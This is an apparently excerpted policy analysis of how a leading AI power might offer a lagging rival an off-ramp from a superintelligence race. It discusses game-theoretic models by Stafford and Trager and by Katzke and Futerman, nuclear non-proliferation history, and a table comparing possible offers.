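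Their argument works only if governments share the belief about decisive advantage. Mazarr does not share it, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment that would give one side control over the other. When he wrote, most reports on official Chinese thinking suggested that China saw no such moment coming and regarded the race as gradual. A state that is behind but thinks this way is not cornered. Mazarr admits that this view could change if either side came to expect a sudden breakthrough.

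Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence, and can do so without being altruistic. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

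But that threshold is low only because winning alone is valued at just 2, since the winner may lose control of its AI, provoke a war or ruin its own democracy. A government that valued winning alone at 9 would cooperate only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did. People who want to race and people who want to cooperate disagree largely about how much winning alone is worth.

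Researchers also disagree about inspections. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, which would make it easier to police. Hendrycks and colleagues say a voluntary halt would fail because militaries want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify compliance. They add that large companies already fund superintelligence projects. If those companies also sell ordinary AI services, inspectors may struggle to tell the two apart, which counts against Katzke and Futerman's optimism.

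As an alternative to threats, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Each would also use its new capabilities with restraint, watch the other closely, keep up in AI and make its society harder to damage. A state that could still retaliate after any attack would have less reason to strike first.

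Mazarr's proposal is a better way out than a threat for a state that is behind and afraid, because it reduces what that state stands to lose. But Mazarr also wants states to hide and disperse their AI infrastructure, which would protect it from attack while making any limits harder to verify. And if both governments are determined not to fall behind, each will see the other's effort to keep up as an attempt to pull ahead.

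### Paying the laggard to stop

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an off-ramp for the laggard. In the model, two states do research that could at any time produce a transformative AI, which would greatly benefit the winner and harm the loser. The leader offers to hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. In return, the laggard stops its own research. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

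The leader gains because it is certain to finish first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents because the laggard uses only what the leader has already tried.

Paying the laggard is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If it received regular payments instead, it would fall further behind every year until it could no longer threaten to rejoin the race. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. Money works better under some conditions, but technology has the advantage when small discoveries come quickly and the transformative one is probably far off.

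Whether a deal works also depends on the size of the gap. In one example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if the leader is three ahead, it would rather not share. In an otherwise identical example where coming second is less damaging, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one. High stakes can therefore make an agreement possible by giving the leader a reason to fear the race.

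Stafford and Trager found versions of the deal that hold when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may decide that such research costs too much for a small chance of winning, particularly when an accident would expose the research.

This off-ramp is weak because the game ends when the leader gets the transformative AI. After that, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader owes it nothing. The deal makes the years before defeat more comfortable but doesn't protect the laggard afterwards, when the commitment problem would be worst. It could satisfy a state that can accept coming second, but not one that expects to be at the winner's mercy.

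Stafford and Trager compare their deal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, but states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The final 1968 text promised these states help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

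The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states will sometimes accept second place in exchange for useful technology, but it is uncertain how much the technology mattered. Many of these states also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The historian Swango denies that the United States ever meant the treaty as a trade. Some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek the bomb, though one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

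A bigger problem is that the superpowers offered this deal to other countries, not to each other. The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal, is closer to an AI race between two great powers. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and to give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, already building a bomb, wanted the American weapons destroyed first and rejected the plan. It tested a bomb three years later. Under the plan, the laggard would have had to accept inspections and stop its programme while the leader kept its advantage. Any similar AI agreement would also have to settle who goes first.

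### What else an offer could contain

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI are aimed at poorer or less advanced countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes shared AI resources and technology as a way to attract states not at the forefront. It cites an argument by Claire Dennis and others that leading states might also support this, because it could increase their share of the world market. Under another proposal, an international organisation would certify states that meet safety standards, and certified states would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

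Neither idea would do much to reassure the second-strongest AI power. Becoming a customer of its rival would leave it dependent, and a trading club led by that rival could look like a new form of sanctions. A joint international laboratory, which several authors have proposed, might do more, because the trailing state's scientists would be inside the leading project. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an international monopoly on advanced research would face some of the obstacles that defeated the atomic plans.

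The table compares what a leader might offer a great-power rival. Its entries are judgements drawn from the models and cases above, since nobody has tried any of these offers.

| Offer | Would the laggard believe it? | Could the leader take it back? | Could governments defend it at home? | Would it reward threats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular payments | Only while it could still rejoin the race | Yes, by stopping them | Very hard for the leader | Yes, openly |
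| Shares in the leader's AI companies | A little more than payments | Yes, by freezing them | Hard for the leader, whose rival would own part of its industry | Yes |
| Use of models on the leader's servers | Yes, from day to day | Yes, within minutes | Fairly easy, as ordinary trade | Very little |
| Copies of older technology | Yes, after delivery | Only what it has not yet delivered | Hard for the leader, easier for the laggard | Yes, if the laggard got it by racing |
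| Verified limits on military use of AI | If inspectors can see enough | Yes, though inspectors might give warning | Easier if both sides accept them | A little |
| A joint slowdown | If each can check the other | Yes, but the laggard could resume too | Easiest, since both sides give something up | A little, since the laggard slows down as well |

A rival that is behind in AI would know that any shares it was offered in an American AI company could be frozen, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The shares would also give it income, which doesn't address its fear of losing its independence.

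Giving the lagging state access to models resembles the monthly oil ration that Washington considered offering Japan, since the leading state could cut it off. Giving it a copy is more like supplying a stockpile it can keep, but thieves or a third country might also get hold of the copy. Sharing older technology is a compromise, because it helps the lagging state stay competitive without giving it the lead.

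Limits on how the leading state uses its AI would address the laggard's main fear most directly. The leading state could, for example, promise not to use AI to track the laggard's nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers. A laggard that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would have much less to fear from coming second. However, inspectors would find it harder to confirm that nobody had used the chips in a data centre for a forbidden military purpose than to count them. The leading state's generals would also object to giving up an advantage that their country had paid for.

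A joint slowdown gives both sides time, which reduces the pressure to gamble before it is too late. It is also easier to explain than the other offers, because both governments can say they have restrained a dangerous rival. But if both states freeze their programmes, the leader stays ahead, and the laggard may see the freeze as locking in its inferior position, as the limits on Japan's navy did. If the leader slows down more, its public may ask why it is giving up its lead.

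These offers all carry some moral hazard. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leading state makes an offer to a laggard only if the laggard is close enough to be dangerous. A state that wants a generous offer therefore has reason to race until it receives one, or to appear more willing to gamble than it is. The leading state could reduce this incentive by making the same offer to every state that meets the conditions, including those that have made no threats.

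### Pacing and the US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for developing the most advanced AI at a more controlled pace. The same month, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Neither is an off-ramp yet. A company can slow down, but it cannot promise China how a later American government will use AI. The dialogue gives the two governments a place to make such promises, but does not commit them to any.

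The dialogue could still be useful before anyone agrees to a limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. The governments could also agree on how to tell an accident from an attack, so that neither mistakes its own failed training run for sabotage by the other.

If Stafford and Trager are right about the size of the gap, the governments may have limited time for anything more ambitious. A leading state will share technology with a rival that could still catch up. Once its lead is large enough, it may feel that it no longer needs a deal, even though that is when the trailing state needs one most.
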